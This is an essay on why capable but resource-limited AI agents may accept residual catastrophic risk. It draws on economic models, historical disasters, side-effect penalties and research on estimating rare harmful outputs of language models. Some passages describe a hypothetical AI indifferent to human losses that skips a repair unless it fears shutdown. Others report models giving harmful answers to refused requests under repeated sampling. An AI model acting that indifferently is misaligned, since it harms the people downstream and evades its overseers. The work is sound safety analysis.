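The second agent spends about half its thinking on an event with a 1 per cent chance, but its loss in that event is still 99 times its loss in normal times. More thinking capacity doesn't change the ratio, since one extra bit, divided equally between the two cases, halves both losses. A good record in normal times is therefore weak evidence that an agent will cope well in a rare event.

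The ratio applies only if the agent gives some thought to both cases. In the first row, if the probability of the rare event fell below about 0.98 per cent, the agent would not think about it at all. It would still know the true probability, but all of its thinking would be more useful elsewhere.

### What makes agents prepare even less

Preparing for normal times can also help in the rare event if similar actions work in both, but in the model it helps little unless the similarity is strong. Even perfect knowledge of the best normal action reduces the variance of the best action in the rare event by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between the two, so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by a quarter.

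An agent that has to learn the probability from experience prepares even less after a long period without the event. In one of Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's examples, the agent starts with a correct estimate of 1 per cent. After 100 periods without the event, its estimate has fallen to 0.5 per cent. The event then happens in the next period, when the agent is unprepared. Its estimate doubles, and it begins to think much more about the event.

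Agents also prepare less when each wants to act as the others do. If the others have thought little about the rare event, each has less to gain from thinking about it. An early version of the working paper suggests this may happen among companies, because managers tend to be punished less for failing when other companies are failing too.

The model also covers *limited liability*, where an agent bears only part of the loss it may cause. Suppose the largest loss an agent can bear is 4. In normal times its error is 1, and thinking harder would reduce the error to 0.5, which lowers the loss from 1 to 0.25. In the rare event its error is 3, and thinking harder would reduce it to 2.5. That lowers the full loss from 9 to 6.25, but the agent bears 4 either way, so it has no reason to think harder in that case.

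Maćkowiak and Wiederholt prove a more general version of this result. Limited liability makes the agent think even less about the rare event if the protection is not too strong and is the same as in normal times, and if the agent starts at least as unsure about the rare event as about normal times. The agent is less prepared for the rare event to begin with, so its losses reach the limit more often. Society bears the losses beyond the limit, so a planner who counted the full loss would want the agent to think more about rare events and less about normal times. An AI agent indifferent to human losses would be an extreme case, which the next section considers.

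### How well the model fits real disasters

Maćkowiak and Wiederholt apply the model to the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. An earthquake and tsunami cut off the power needed to cool the reactors. Workers had to release pressure from one reactor, but the emergency manual had no instructions for doing so without electricity. They improvised, and the pressure began to fall, but a hydrogen explosion soon destroyed the reactor building.

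The hazard had a precedent. In 869, an earthquake sent a tsunami more than two miles inland in the same region, and a safety commission discussed that tsunami in 2009 with officials from the plant's owner, Tepco, in the room. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt argue that the low probability of such an event and the company's limited liability explain the gap in the manual.

They interpret the 2008 collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers similarly. At the meeting in New York on the weekend before the bankruptcy, officials and bankers spent most of their time planning a sale of the bank and little on what to do if nobody would buy it. Market prices had implied an average default probability of about 3 per cent over the previous year, assuming investors wanted no extra payment for taking risks.

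These cases fit the model but don't test it, because Maćkowiak and Wiederholt chose events that went badly and did not compare them with rare events for which people were ready. Tepco's officials had heard about an ancient tsunami, but that doesn't show that anyone weighed the risk and decided to leave a page out of the manual. An organisation could be equally unprepared through habit. The agents in the model are *consciously* unprepared because they know the probabilities and can work out how to divide their limited thinking without using any of that thinking to do so, which a real bounded agent could not do.

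The model also concerns preparing for contingencies that the agent has already listed. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt assume that the information needed for a good response is available, and they distinguish using it from discovering new information, for example through research. The Fukushima manual lacked instructions for a loss of power, a contingency that any nuclear plant operator can name. The river agent is worried about a flaw that it can't name. It could treat "something we missed" as one more contingency and prepare for it in a general way, with spare spillway capacity and an evacuation plan, but it can't work out the best response to a particular flaw before it knows what the flaw is.

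## Whether a capable enough agent would be too careful to cause a disaster by accident

The river agent accepts a small risk because another day of checking isn't worth its cost. Four premises together imply that a bounded-optimal superhuman agent would sometimes do the same:

1. The agent's computing power is finite, so it cannot trace every consequence of its plans.
2. Some possible harms cost more to check for than the agent expects the check to save.
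3. The agent counts a catastrophe as a finite loss.
4. In some of these cases, no alternative is both perfectly safe and equally good. Doing nothing counts as an alternative.

If all four are true, the agent will sometimes act while some risk remains, because no further check is worth doing and going ahead still has the highest expected utility. This rules out perfect safety, but it is a modest conclusion because it doesn't establish how large the remaining risk is, and even a risk of 1 in 10^30 would be consistent with it.

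The premise about finite computing power is the hardest to deny, since no physical agent can be perfectly rational. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) calls agents that only approximate utility maximisation "pseudo-agents" and includes people among them. Another of her examples is a machine made of a huge number of "if X, then Y" rules, which might tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to tidy it. Like program A, such a machine could take a risk without considering it.

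The next section examines the empirical question of whether checks come to require too many resources. The other two premises depend more on the agent's values and options.

### Why foresight might grow with power

Many people would expect a superhuman agent to be too competent to cause a disaster by accident. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) argues that a superintelligence would reduce the risk of accidents with new technologies because it would make fewer mistakes, recognise more often when precautions are needed, and take them competently. This is part of his case for developing superintelligence before other dangerous technologies, such as advanced nanotechnology.

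Pinker discusses an example similar to the river scheme, in which an AI with the goal of maintaining the water level behind a dam floods a town. He thinks such stories misunderstand intelligence. In his view, the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is part of intelligence, not an extra feature that engineers might forget to install.

A commenter on *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* goes further and expects mistakes to disappear almost entirely at extreme levels of intelligence. The commenter argues that a very capable agent could fit simulations to its data instead of a loose statistical model. A simulation of a river might contain a million parcels of water that all follow the same few rules, so the agent would have to estimate far fewer unknowns than the number of parcels suggests. It could then use detailed simulations to build less compute-intensive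 ones of larger systems.

Together, these points make a serious argument that a capable enough agent would be too careful to cause a disaster by accident. The knowledge that lets an agent redesign a river also helps it foresee what the new river will do, and an agent that cares about the outcome has good reason to use that knowledge. If the river agent thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal flaw, the expected loss would be $1 billion, and it would accept up to 100 days of delay to remove the flaw for certain.

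An agent can learn how to make something work long before it learns enough to foresee the effects. Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants in the late 1920s and checked for the dangers they knew about. Part of the attraction was that the gases were neither flammable nor very toxic, unlike many of the refrigerants they replaced. In 1974, more than four decades later, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer.

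Pinker also notes that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent from their twentieth-century highs. He credits governments and engineers who learned from accident statistics. That is good evidence that capable societies become more careful, but they learned from accidents that had already happened. An agent can learn from small failures and near misses in the same way, but it can't wait until several irreversible catastrophes have happened before improving its estimates.

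### Mistakes at the edge of an agent's ability

The writer juggins, who published *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* on LessWrong in January 2025, argues that a superintelligence could easily defeat humanity if it wanted to, but might also kill everyone by accident while attempting some very advanced physics. In replies to commenters, juggins distinguishes knowing facts from knowing how to do something, and argues that even theoretical knowledge mostly comes from trying things and recording what happens. An agent that attempts something radically new has no such record to draw on.

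One commenter objects that existing data may contain much more practical knowledge than people have extracted, so a superintelligence might get many things right on the first try that no human has ever attempted. The history of nuclear weapons includes both a first-try success and a serious miscalculation. American physicists were confident enough in the design of the Hiroshima bomb that they never tested the complete weapon before using it. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, however, some of the most capable physicists in the world expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, mainly because their model omitted an important reaction in a form of lithium that they had assumed would contribute very little. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

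More intelligence would presumably have caught the lithium error, but it would also have let the physicists attempt harder things. It is unclear from examples like these whether the second effect cancels the first. juggins also allows that an agent might realise it could make self-destructive mistakes and become reluctant to do some of the things people ask of it. Knowing its limits would make such an agent safer.

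Other agents are harder to predict than water or lithium. The commenter who expects mistakes to vanish makes an exception for smarter superintelligences, arguing that simulating one amounts to building it. *Humble Superintelligence* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) extends this to rivals of similar ability. Predicting what another superintelligent AI will do may require an agent to carry out all of that AI's reasoning itself. Neither can do this in time if both are working at full capacity and responding to each other.

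Suppose another superhuman agent controls the dams upstream, and a third trades the electricity. Giving all three faster computers would not necessarily make the river easier to predict, because each would have to anticipate more complicated behaviour from the other two. This difficulty would arise even in quite ordinary projects, without any exotic physics.

The competence argument is therefore strongest when an agent works on familiar problems in an environment that doesn't react to its actions. Even there, Bostrom claims only that mistakes become less likely, which is consistent with all four premises.

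### Refusing all catastrophic risk

A designer could refuse to treat catastrophe as a finite loss and instead forbid the agent to do anything that might cause one. This would rule out every option if they all carry some risk, including leaving the river alone to flood. Treating the loss as infinite has a similar problem. Every option with a positive chance of catastrophe then has an expected utility of minus infinity, so the agent ranks a 1 in 10 chance of disaster the same as a 1 in 10 billion chance.

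The agent could instead minimise the chance of catastrophe and consider everything else only to break ties. It could then compare its options, but it would give up any benefit for even the smallest reduction in risk. For example, it would leave millions of people without electricity to lower the risk from 1 in a trillion to 1 in 2 trillion.

Another version forbids the agent to cause a catastrophe but not to let one happen, so doing nothing is always permissible. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2021) argue that people who accept a similar rule, the ordinary moral constraint against doing harm as opposed to allowing it, should do as little as possible. Even a trip to the shops slightly changes the timing of other people's days, and over the long run such changes affect who is born and who dies in accidents.

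That conclusion is absurd for a person but less absurd for a machine, because a designer might be happy with an AI that answers questions and refuses to dam rivers. But the people who would have benefited from the dams lose out, and somebody else may build them with a less cautious agent.

A threshold is more practical. Suppose the river agent may build only if the residual risk is below 1 in a million. If the risk is 1 in 50,000 and each day of checking halves it, the agent needs five more days, which cost $50 million and reduce the expected loss by about $19 million. That might be a reasonable price for a clear rule. On the fifth day, the agent pays $10 million to lower the risk from 1 in 800,000 to 1 in 1.6 million. An agent that weighed costs against benefits would do this only if the collapse would cost at least $16 trillion. So in this case, the threshold has much the same effect as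 assuming a larger finite loss.

Threshold rules can also give conflicting verdicts on single actions and combinations of them. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to stop him is to shoot him. Suppose this is permissible if he means to kill them but absolutely wrong if he is innocent. A threshold rule allows the shot when the chance that he is innocent is low enough. If a second skier endangers another group in the same way, the chance of innocence may be just low enough for each skier, while the chance that at least one of them is innocent is too high. The rule then permits each shot on its own but forbids firing both.

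The same difficulty arose for an agent that rounds small probabilities down to zero. A limit on the agent's total risk would help here too, but the agent would still accept some risk on each project.

### Waiting, small steps and asking people

An agent might not need to accept the risk if it can find a safer way to get the same result. Schwitzgebel thinks designers could probably make a superintelligent AI humble, cautious and unwilling to act alone. Such an agent would first test an intervention, seek approval, take a small step, and then wait to see the results. Schwitzgebel compares this approach with Edmund Burke's response to the French Revolution. Burke argued that sudden change has wide and unforeseeable consequences, while existing institutions have at least lasted.

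Some agents lose very little by waiting. The commenter who expects mistakes to disappear points out that the universe might last a trillion years, so starting a major project 1,000 years earlier has negligible benefit. If value builds up evenly over that time, a delay of 1,000 years loses one-billionth of it, so the delay is worthwhile if the extra planning reduces the chance of losing everything by more than 1 in a billion. Such an agent would be far more cautious than the river agent, but even it should act once another 1,000 years of planning would reduce the risk by less than 1 in a billion.

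Trials are often more informative than further thought, because they can reveal things the agent's model omits. Suppose the river agent could build a pilot section that would have a four in five chance of revealing any fatal flaw. The pilot would delay the scheme by 90 days and cost $900 million. If the agent trusts its estimate of 1 in 50,000, the pilot would save an expected $16 million and isn't worth building.

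A humbler agent might think there is a 1 in 10 chance that its estimate is too low by a factor of 1,000, which would make the true risk 1 in 50. Averaging the two possibilities gives a risk of about 1 in 500. The pilot now saves an expected $1.6 billion, so the agent should build it. In this example, most of the pilot's value comes from the agent's doubts about its own estimate. If the pilot finds nothing, the agent can be more confident in that estimate, but some risk remains.

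A trial can itself also be dangerous. The Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976 while its reservoir was filling for the first time, and 11 people died. Filling a reservoir slowly gives engineers a chance to notice leaks and lower the water, but the water must eventually rise high enough that a failure would be serious. A pilot section may also miss a fault that appears only when all the gates operate together.

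Asking other people is a different kind of check. Schwitzgebel's example is a professor who knows far more about Kant than any student in the class but accepts that a student could be right about a particular passage. Likewise, a farmer beside the river may know about an old mine that no survey recorded.

Seeking approval also protects against the most optimistic agent in a group. Schwitzgebel notes that if any one agent can carry out a plan alone, the plan will go ahead even if 99 per cent of the others think it a bad idea. Suppose 100 agents can each start the same dangerous scheme, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one starts it is about 63 per cent. If a majority has to agree, the chance is practically zero. This protection depends on the agents making different mistakes, so 100 copies of one AI system would provide much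 less protection. The next section covers the limits to how much an agent can learn by asking for help.

All these precautions take time, and competition increases the expected loss from each day of delay. Suppose that each day brings a 1 in 1,000 chance that a rival will build its own scheme on the river, and that the rival's scheme would have a 1 in 100 chance of a fatal flaw. This adds $10 million to the expected loss from waiting a day, which was already $10 million. The river agent should now stop checking once the risk falls to about 1 in 25,000, instead of 1 in 50,000. It cares just as much about the people downstream, but it accepts twice the risk because it expects its rival to be careless. If the rival reasons the same way, each agent's haste gives the other a reason to hurry.

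An agreement between the rivals could remove that pressure, if each could verify that the other was keeping to it. Small tasks may not pose a problem, since the agent can often find an option that is safe enough for practical purposes and takes almost no extra time or effort. Large projects that compete for time and are hard to reverse are much less likely to have a perfectly safe and equally good alternative.

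### Whose loss the agent counts

So far the river agent has counted the full trillion dollars in losses, as the people downstream would want. An agent that counted only its owner's losses would check less, and one that was indifferent to people would check only for flaws that interfered with its own goal.

The difference would be obvious if, just before work began, somebody found a flaw that would flood a town but leave the turbines running, and that would take a week to repair. The agent that shares the human stake would repair it. The agent that counts the owner's losses would repair it if the likely compensation was more than the cost of a week's delay. The indifferent agent would start work on time, unless it expected people to punish it or shut it down. If nobody had found the flaw, all three might have built the same dams and flooded the same town. The disaster would have been an accident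 if the first agent had built the dams, but neglect if the third had, because the third had no reason to look for flaws.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) similarly distinguishes failures of competence from *misaligned* behaviour, which is unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with the system's objectives. An AI that tries to make money on the stock market but loses it because of a wrong forecast is incompetent but not misaligned. An AI whose flawed objectives make it send electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms is misaligned, even if it runs the grid skilfully. Carlsmith doubts that the distinction will always be easy to draw.

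The blog post *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* argues that some apparent incompetence is a reason to worry more about AI. AI systems learn whatever behaviour earns a reward in training, so a system that does a job badly may be pursuing something other than the job. An agent could produce a careless river plan because it lacks the ability to check the plan, or because its training never rewarded checking.

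Carlsmith also considers accidents less threatening than misaligned attempts to gain power. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't work against the people cleaning it up, whereas a power-seeking AI would. That is a good reason to expect people to recover from most accidents, but it is less reassuring about an accident so large that nobody is left to respond. Good objectives don't rule out such an accident either, since Carlsmith accepts that there will always be possible circumstances in which a fully aligned system makes a catastrophic mistake.

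The agent that counts only part of the loss resembles a company that cannot pay for the damage it may do. Shavell (1986) calls this *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone who causes harm can lose no more than they own, so they treat any larger harm as if it were only that large and take too little care.

Suppose a haulage firm could spend $4,000 on better brakes, which would reduce the chance of a $1 million accident from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. The brakes save an expected $5,000, so the firm should buy them. But even if the law makes the firm pay for every accident, a firm with $500,000 can't lose more than that, so the brakes save it only an expected $2,500 and it won't buy them. The firm needs at least $800,000 to break even on the brakes.

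Shavell shows that a negligence rule works better for some of these firms. Under this rule, a firm with good brakes owes nothing after an accident, so buying them removes all of its liability. The firm with $500,000 has an expected liability of $5,000, so it buys the brakes. A firm with less than $400,000 still doesn't. The negligence rule also requires a court to know which precautions were reasonable, which would be hard to judge for a superhuman agent's plans.

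An AI system may have no assets to lose, and its developer could not pay for a trillion-dollar disaster. Insurance could help with smaller losses, but the developer has little reason to insure against harm to others that it would never have to pay for. Grace expects economic pressure to favour AI systems whose side effects are not bad enough to deter users. She adds that the result would probably still be worse than society would choose, because some side effects fall on people other than the users. The earlier theorem on limited liability suggests that such agents would be especially careless about rare disasters.

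An indifferent agent may still protect people when their safety is useful to it. For example, it would avoid a flood that would also destroy its turbines. But greater foresight would not lead it to protect people whose survival doesn't affect its goal. Pinker's claim that intelligence includes balancing conflicting goals applies only to goals the agent has.

### Putting the loss into the objective

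If an agent's goal leaves out the people it might harm, a designer could add a penalty for side effects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way, because its goal doesn't mention vases. Because designers can't list every object a robot should leave alone, the paper suggests penalising change to the environment in general, among other approaches.

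A robot penalized for all change might try to stop changes that have nothing to do with it, such as a person eating lunch. *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (Krakovna et al., 2018) instead penalizes the agent for situations it can no longer reach but could have reached had it done nothing. Breaking a vase puts every situation with an intact vase out of reach, so it brings a large penalty, while moving a chair brings almost none.

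Comparing an agent's effects with doing nothing can lead it to undo its own useful work. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the robot tries to keep the final result close to a world in which it never acted, it collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase breaks in that world. They avoid this by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that step.

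*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), considers how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Leaving out a scaling factor, the agent maximises:

R(s, a) − λ × average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Here R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for action a in situation s. Qᵢ measures how well the agent could pursue another goal i after the action, or after doing nothing. The designer chooses λ, the weight of the penalty.

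Suppose one river plan has a reward of 100 and changes the agent's ability to pursue the other goals by an average of 30. A gentler plan has a reward of 80 and an average change of 5. With λ at 0.5, the agent prefers the first plan, by 85 to 77.5. With λ at 1, it prefers the gentler plan, by 75 to 70. With λ at 20, both plans score below zero and the agent does nothing. Setting λ too high therefore has the same effect as an absolute ban.

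The penalty's main advantage is that the designer doesn't need to know what people value. But it measures the agent's own abilities, which may be a poor guide to what people would lose. For example, an agent might be just as able to irrigate a valley after everyone living there has left. The penalty also applies equally to large improvements and large losses, so it suits a household robot better than a project meant to change a river.

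These methods have worked in small simulated worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a set of grid puzzles in which an agent must build or remove patterns without disturbing others. The agent avoided many side effects and still completed the tasks when it preserved its ability to pursue just one randomly generated goal.

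*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) combines a version of the same penalty with separate objectives for deferring to people, keeping the off switch available and telling the truth. The weights are far enough apart that the task reward can never outweigh the safety objectives. Nayebi proves a limit on the chance of a safety violation when the agent's learned objectives and planning are both imperfect. This guarantee is more useful for a finite agent than one that assumes perfect planning, but the limit is low only if the agent's errors are small.

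A side-effect penalty can give an indifferent agent a reason to look for harm and to avoid the harm it finds. But the penalty is based on the changes the agent predicts, so if the river agent doesn't notice that its dams will collapse, the collapse adds nothing to the penalty. The penalty covers such a flaw only if the agent also counts the harm it may have missed.

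## How far more checking can lower the risk

Even when an agent has every reason to look for harm, how much risk it can remove depends on what each further check reveals. In the river example, each extra day of checking had an even chance of finding a fatal flaw. Real checks often become less productive as they go on, and some errors escape the same check no matter how often the agent repeats it.

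### What plain simulation buys

The simplest check is to simulate the plan many times under random conditions. Suppose the river agent simulates single years of operation, with storms and equipment faults occurring as often as they really do, and the dams collapse in a fraction p of those years. The chance that n simulated years all miss the collapse is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the number of runs needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the collapse at least once:

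n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Detecting a hazard of 1 in 50,000 takes about 150,000 simulated years, and detecting a hazard of 1 in a billion takes about 3 billion. If the hazard never occurs in n runs, the agent can be 95 per cent confident that its probability is below about 3/n, provided the simulator is accurate.

To halve that limit, the agent has to do as many new runs as it has already done. Suppose it does a million runs a day. After one day without a collapse, the limit is 3 in a million, so with a $1 trillion loss the expected loss is at most $3 million per year of operation. A second day without a collapse lowers this maximum by $1.5 million, but the hundredth lowers it by only about $300. Each tenfold reduction in the limit reached in a given time requires a computer ten times faster.

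Estimating a hazard's probability takes even more runs than seeing it once. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate that estimating a probability p with a standard error of 10 per cent of p takes roughly 100/p ordinary runs, or about 100 billion if p is one in a billion.

### Searching where harm is likeliest

An agent can check much more effectively if it knows which conditions are dangerous. In *importance sampling*, it simulates those conditions more often than they occur, then corrects for the oversampling. Utility-weighted sampling, described earlier, applies the same correction.

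Suppose the dams collapse only if a severe storm (a 1 in 100 chance each year) coincides with jammed spillway gates (1 in 1,000) and a power failure (1 in 100). If these are independent, the chance of a collapse is 1 in 10 million a year, and plain simulation needs about 30 million runs for a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one collapse. The agent could instead give each of the three conditions an even chance in every run. On average, one run in eight then ends in collapse, so 23 runs are enough for the same 95 per cent chance. To correct for the inflated probabilities, the agent counts each collapse as 0.0000008, the ratio of its true probability to its simulated one, and averages over all the runs. The expected result is again 1 in 10 million, and about 700 runs bring the standard error down to 10 per cent of that figure.

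Now suppose the dams can also collapse in ordinary weather, through a timing fault in two relays that has a 1 in a million chance of occurring each year. The agent hasn't thought of this fault, so its simulations include it only at the natural rate. The chance that it appears in any of the 700 runs is about 0.07 per cent. The agent would almost certainly report a risk of 1 in 10 million, with a small margin of error, when the true risk is 11 times as high.

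Another method, *multilevel splitting*, estimates the probability of a disaster in stages. The agent simulates the river until a tenth of the runs reach some worrying water level. It discards the others, copies the ones that got there, and continues to a higher level. If a collapse is nine such stages away, its probability is about 1 in a billion, and with 1,000 runs per stage the agent needs only about 9,000 runs, plus some work to keep the copies from being too alike. This works well for floods because they rise gradually, but it is much less useful for a fault that gives no sign of getting closer.

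It can be easy to estimate how likely an event is even when finding an example of it is impractical. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a 256-bit number. Nobody has a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the outputs as random gives an estimated probability of 1 in 2^256 for that output. An agent might likewise be able to estimate how often its plan fails without finding a failure, if it understands the plan's structure well enough.

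### Measuring rare failures in language models

Researchers have tested such methods on language models, where even a very rare failure will occur if people send billions of queries. The methods are easier to test on language models than on rivers, because researchers can sometimes run a small model billions of times to find the right answer.

Wu and Hilton, of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, studied how often random text would make a model with one, two or four layers choose a particular next token. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each of eight kinds of text. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs. The true probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, so plain sampling would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

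The most accurate methods searched for text that triggered the chosen token. Another method recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary text, split each record into two parts, and recombined the parts as if they were independent, turning n records into n² artificial ones. It was less accurate than searching but more accurate than plain sampling, and it didn't need to find any text that triggered the token.

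*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that the search methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The paper's own method applies multilevel splitting to the model's internal activity. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, it beat the recombination method on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalised much more, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate. For a dam, overestimating the risk causes delay, but underestimating it may lead to a collapse, so the less accurate method could be the better choice.

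A more ambitious approach estimates a network's behaviour without running it on any inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this for simple networks by tracking the statistics of their internal activity from layer to layer. Its guarantee holds on average over random weights as the networks become infinitely wide. Trained networks don't have random weights, so the result doesn't yet give us a way to certify them.

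Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely response to each. Over 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests.

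Angell and colleagues estimated such rates with less work by changing each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correcting for the change. They matched the estimates from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the rates varied enormously with wording. They estimated that the model Phi-4 would answer one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes harmfully about once in a million tries, but would answer a paraphrase of it harmfully 19 per cent of the time. A very precise estimate for one version of a situation can therefore be nearly useless for another that looks equivalent.

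Yang and colleagues retrain a copy of the model to make the rare event common, then use the copy for importance sampling. In their most easily verified tests, this was on average over 800 times more efficient than plain sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, even with training included. With 128 samples from the language model GPT-2 Small, typically 95 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the truth. The events were mostly appearances of particular tokens, which are much easier to define than a disaster. The largest model tested had about 2.6 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues also warn that their measure of an estimate's stability can look good even when the samples have missed an entire way for the event to occur, a problem the river agent also had with its relays.

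It may also be possible to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by researchers at the AI developer Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each query in a set was to produce a bad answer. They rescaled the ten highest probabilities, fitted a line to them, and extended it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. When they used 100 to 1,000 queries to make predictions about 10,000 to 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true figure 72 per cent of the time. They underestimated it 34 per cent of the time.

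These forecasts assume that later queries resemble the tested ones, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when they don't. A river planner can similarly extrapolate from recorded floods to larger ones, but even a long record of floods does not help predict a software fault.

### When the analysis itself is wrong

All of these estimates depend on an analysis that could contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk *given that the calculation is sound*. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the full risk is:

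P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the estimated risk is 1 in a billion, but the analysis behind it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The second part of the formula is then 1 in a million, so the total risk is about 1 in a million, a thousand times higher than the estimate.

The table shows what happens to the total if the agent improves its simulations without making the analysis any less likely to be flawed.

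| Risk if the analysis is sound | Total risk | Expected loss if a collapse costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1.999 in a million | $1,999,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1.001 in a million | $1,001,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1.000 in a million | $1,000,000 |

With plain simulation, going from the second row to the third raises the number of runs from about 3 billion to 3 trillion and saves about $1,000. Halving the chance that the analysis is flawed would save about $500,000. Past a certain point, a well-designed agent should therefore test its model instead of running more simulations.

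This changes the stopping rule for the river. An accepted risk of 1 in 50,000 made sense because each day of checking halved the risk. Suppose instead that the analysis has a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, and that a flawed analysis means a 1 in 100 chance of collapse. Simulation alone can't bring the total risk below 1 in 10,000. Another day of simulation would then waste $10 million, even though the expected loss is still at least $100 million. The agent would have to find a different kind of check, such as a pilot section, or decide whether the scheme is worth the remaining risk.

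#### The Castle Bravo test

The 1954 Castle Bravo test yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers misjudged lithium-7, one of two forms of lithium in the bomb's fuel. They expected the other form, lithium-6, to produce tritium, which fuses readily, and treated lithium-7 as nearly inert. But the explosion's fast neutrons also split lithium-7, which released more tritium and raised the yield.

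Ord and colleagues divide errors into those of theory, model and calculation, and classify this one as a model error. The designers understood the relevant physics but left an important reaction out of their description of the bomb. A faster computer could have repeated the calculation a million times with small variations in timing and materials, and every run would have left out the same reaction. An experiment on how lithium-7 behaves when fast neutrons hit it would have been more useful.

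#### How often analyses are flawed

Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They add that many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. Long arguments are also more likely to contain an error than short ones. If an analysis has 30 steps, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 per cent.

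A superhuman agent would presumably make fewer mistakes, but its advantage may be greater for some kinds of error than for others. Suppose the chance of an error is 1 in 10,000 for the theory, 1 in 200 for the model and 1 in 1,000 for the calculation. The chance of at least one error is then about 0.61 per cent. Perfect arithmetic would lower it only to 0.51 per cent, because most of the risk comes from what the model omits. More capable agents should also be better at noticing omissions, which would reduce that remaining risk, but running the same model again doesn't.

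An independent second analysis can greatly reduce the risk. If each analysis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, there is a 1 in a million chance that both are. In the example with a calculated risk of 1 in a billion, the total risk falls from 1 in a million to about 2 in a billion. But if the two analyses share an assumption that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the total risk is about 1 in 10 million, some 50 times higher. An agent would therefore gain more from an analysis that used different data and methods than from one by a copy of itself.

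An unknown error could also mean that the true risk is lower, but Ord and colleagues argue that when the calculated risk is tiny, almost any other figure would be higher. They also answer the objection that their argument would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Where no mechanism is plausible, they reply, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. The river agent can't dismiss its risk this way, because how a dam can destroy a valley is well known.

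It is harder to estimate how likely a catastrophe would be if the analysis were wrong. Ord and colleagues admit that people usually have very little idea. Their example uses a guess of 1 in 1,000, and changing it to 1 in a million would lower the total estimated risk from about 1 in a million to about 2 in a billion. The formula therefore sets no general minimum for the risk, though it does show which quantities an agent has to estimate before it can trust a very small risk estimate.

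### Why a bigger computer does not remove the limit

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why an agent that is part of its world cannot, in general, replace its simplified model with an exact one, even with far more computing power. The agent is smaller than the world, so it cannot hold a complete, detailed copy of it. Such a copy would also have to include the agent itself, with its copy of the world inside it.

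Javed and Sutton (2024) apply a similar idea to machine learning. Their *big world hypothesis* is that in many problems the world is far larger than the agent, so the agent has to rely on approximations even after a lot of learning. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, stress that such an agent must choose which information to take in and which to keep. The river agent might discard a century of soil records to make room for something more useful, and later consider a design for which those records matter.

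Researchers have tried to make the big world hypothesis precise by limiting how much information an agent can hold. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) argues that no artificial limit is necessary, because an agent that is itself a computation inside a larger one always has less capacity than its surroundings. This remains true if the agent is made larger, although it can then represent more of the world.

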